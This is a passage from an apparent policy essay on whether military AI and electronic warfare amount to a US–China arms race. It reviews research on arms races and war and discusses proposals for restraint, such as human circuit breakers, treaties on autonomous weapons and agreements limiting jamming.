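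Looser definitions give a different answer. Smith treats arms races as lasting rivalries that lead hostile powers to compete for military capability, which plainly covers the United States and China. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects that profit drives most AI development and that analysts have so many measures to choose from that they can support almost any story.

Biologists use the term "arms race" for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other. Scharre concedes that military AI could lead to this kind of arms race in decision speed. Jamming already resembles one. *Security Engineering*, a textbook on computer security, calls electronic warfare the only area of electronic security where capable opponents have long developed attack and defence in response to each other, and this continues in the weekly changes on the Ukrainian front. But an army can change its frequencies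 every week without a larger budget, so rapid adaptation is poor evidence of rising spending.

### Judgement and confusion

Other sceptics doubt that AI will give anyone the information advantage that governments hope to buy. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machine learning makes only prediction easier, by which they mean filling in missing information from data. A military decision also needs judgement about what matters. Software may estimate a 90 per cent chance that a building is a command post, but someone still has to decide whether a 10 per cent chance of hitting a clinic is acceptable.

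As AI makes prediction easier, good data and good judgement become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect both to be attacked by opponents, who can jam sensors, plant false data and create situations unlike those in the software's training data. If so, an army that buys AI will need more skilled people, not fewer, and its rivals have less to fear from the purchase than they might infer from its price.

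AI now does much of the planning and analysis that needed people in 2022, so the line between prediction and judgement has moved. The argument about values has held up better, because a more capable system can describe the consequences of a strike more accurately, but that does not settle how much risk to civilians a government should accept. The objection mostly does not apply to terminal guidance, where a pilot has already made the judgement and the software only has to keep the target in view.

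In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Lindsay argues that more information often brings more confusion. Units adapt their systems to local needs, the systems stop fitting together, and staff spend their time managing data instead of understanding the enemy. He drew partly on his service with a special operations unit in Iraq, where he saw an elaborate information system reinforce the unit's existing preference for raids. He also describes a success in the Battle of Britain in 1940, when the Royal Air Force turned radar reports into orders for its fighters very effectively, helped by a well-defined problem and an organisation built to fit it.

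Collecting more data can increase false alarms without revealing more targets. Suppose that software examines 10,000 objects a day, of which 20 are real targets, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It produces about 100 false alarms and finds at most 20 targets. If new sensors raise the number of objects to 100,000 but reveal no more targets, the software produces about 1,000 false alarms. Better software can reduce the error rate, but decoys and jamming raise it.

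A defense ministry confused by too much data may spend more on software to sort it. If Lindsay is right, part of the growth in military AI is a response to problems created by the military's own earlier information systems rather than by an enemy.

### Arms races and war

To test whether arms races lead to war, Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race but only 3 of the other 71, though these figures may not be reliable.

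Later researchers found serious flaws in Wallace's study. It split large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of its cases. When Paul Diehl reanalysed the question in 1983 with different measures, he found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most wars had no such build-up before them. Richardson had already noted that historians mentioned arms races for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

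The research that Emery-Xu and colleagues review has mixed findings. Horn (1987) found that short bursts of rapid arming do not raise the risk of war. Sample (1997) found that most arms races are associated with a greater chance of conflict, but not those that involve nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. The cause of this association is uncertain. Two countries that expect to fight each other will buy weapons first, so the expectation may explain both the arms race and the war.

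These studies count total military spending or arms, mostly from before computers mattered. None measured AI or electronic warfare, which were too small or too secret to appear in the data. Sample's exception for nuclear build-ups may be relevant to the United States and China, but nuclear weapons could prevent a deliberate war without preventing an accidental clash between autonomous weapons.

### Proposals for restraint

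According to Rodriguez, Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because of their military value. He prefers "circuit breakers", a term he borrows from stock exchanges, which halt trading when automated systems cause prices to fall too quickly. A regulator can impose the halt on an exchange, but states would have to agree on one themselves, for example by keeping a person in charge of any decision to widen a conflict.

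In his 2021 article, Scharre also recommended thorough testing, openness about how states test, and joint declarations or codes of conduct. He advised governments to stop claiming that they are in an arms race, since the claim encourages rivals to rush. These measures require less of governments than a ban does, and a state can adopt some of them alone. However, a state can also easily abandon them when an enemy starts jamming its drones.

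In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. Such a treaty would be hard to verify because a software update can remove a drone's need to wait for human approval. Limits on how long or how far a weapon may fly without contact with its operator would be easier to check, at least in tests.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain modelled on nuclear energy, in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both would keep the agreement out of self-interest. The idea suits methods for testing AI better than methods for resisting jamming, because sharing anti-jamming methods would show a rival how to defeat them.

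International agreements have restricted jamming for decades. The rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, prohibit harmful interference, but its constitution lets states run military radio equipment largely as they wish. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment each used to check the other's compliance. In 1989 they agreed to avoid peacetime interference with each other's command networks if it could injure people or damage equipment.

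A similar agreement today could protect missile-warning satellites, the links that control nuclear forces, and the navigation signals that airliners use. Each side would gain from knowing that its rival could still detect missile launches and command its nuclear forces in a crisis. Navigation would be the hardest to include, because drones and airliners use the same satellites, and a country under attack from drones will not readily promise not to interfere with their signals.
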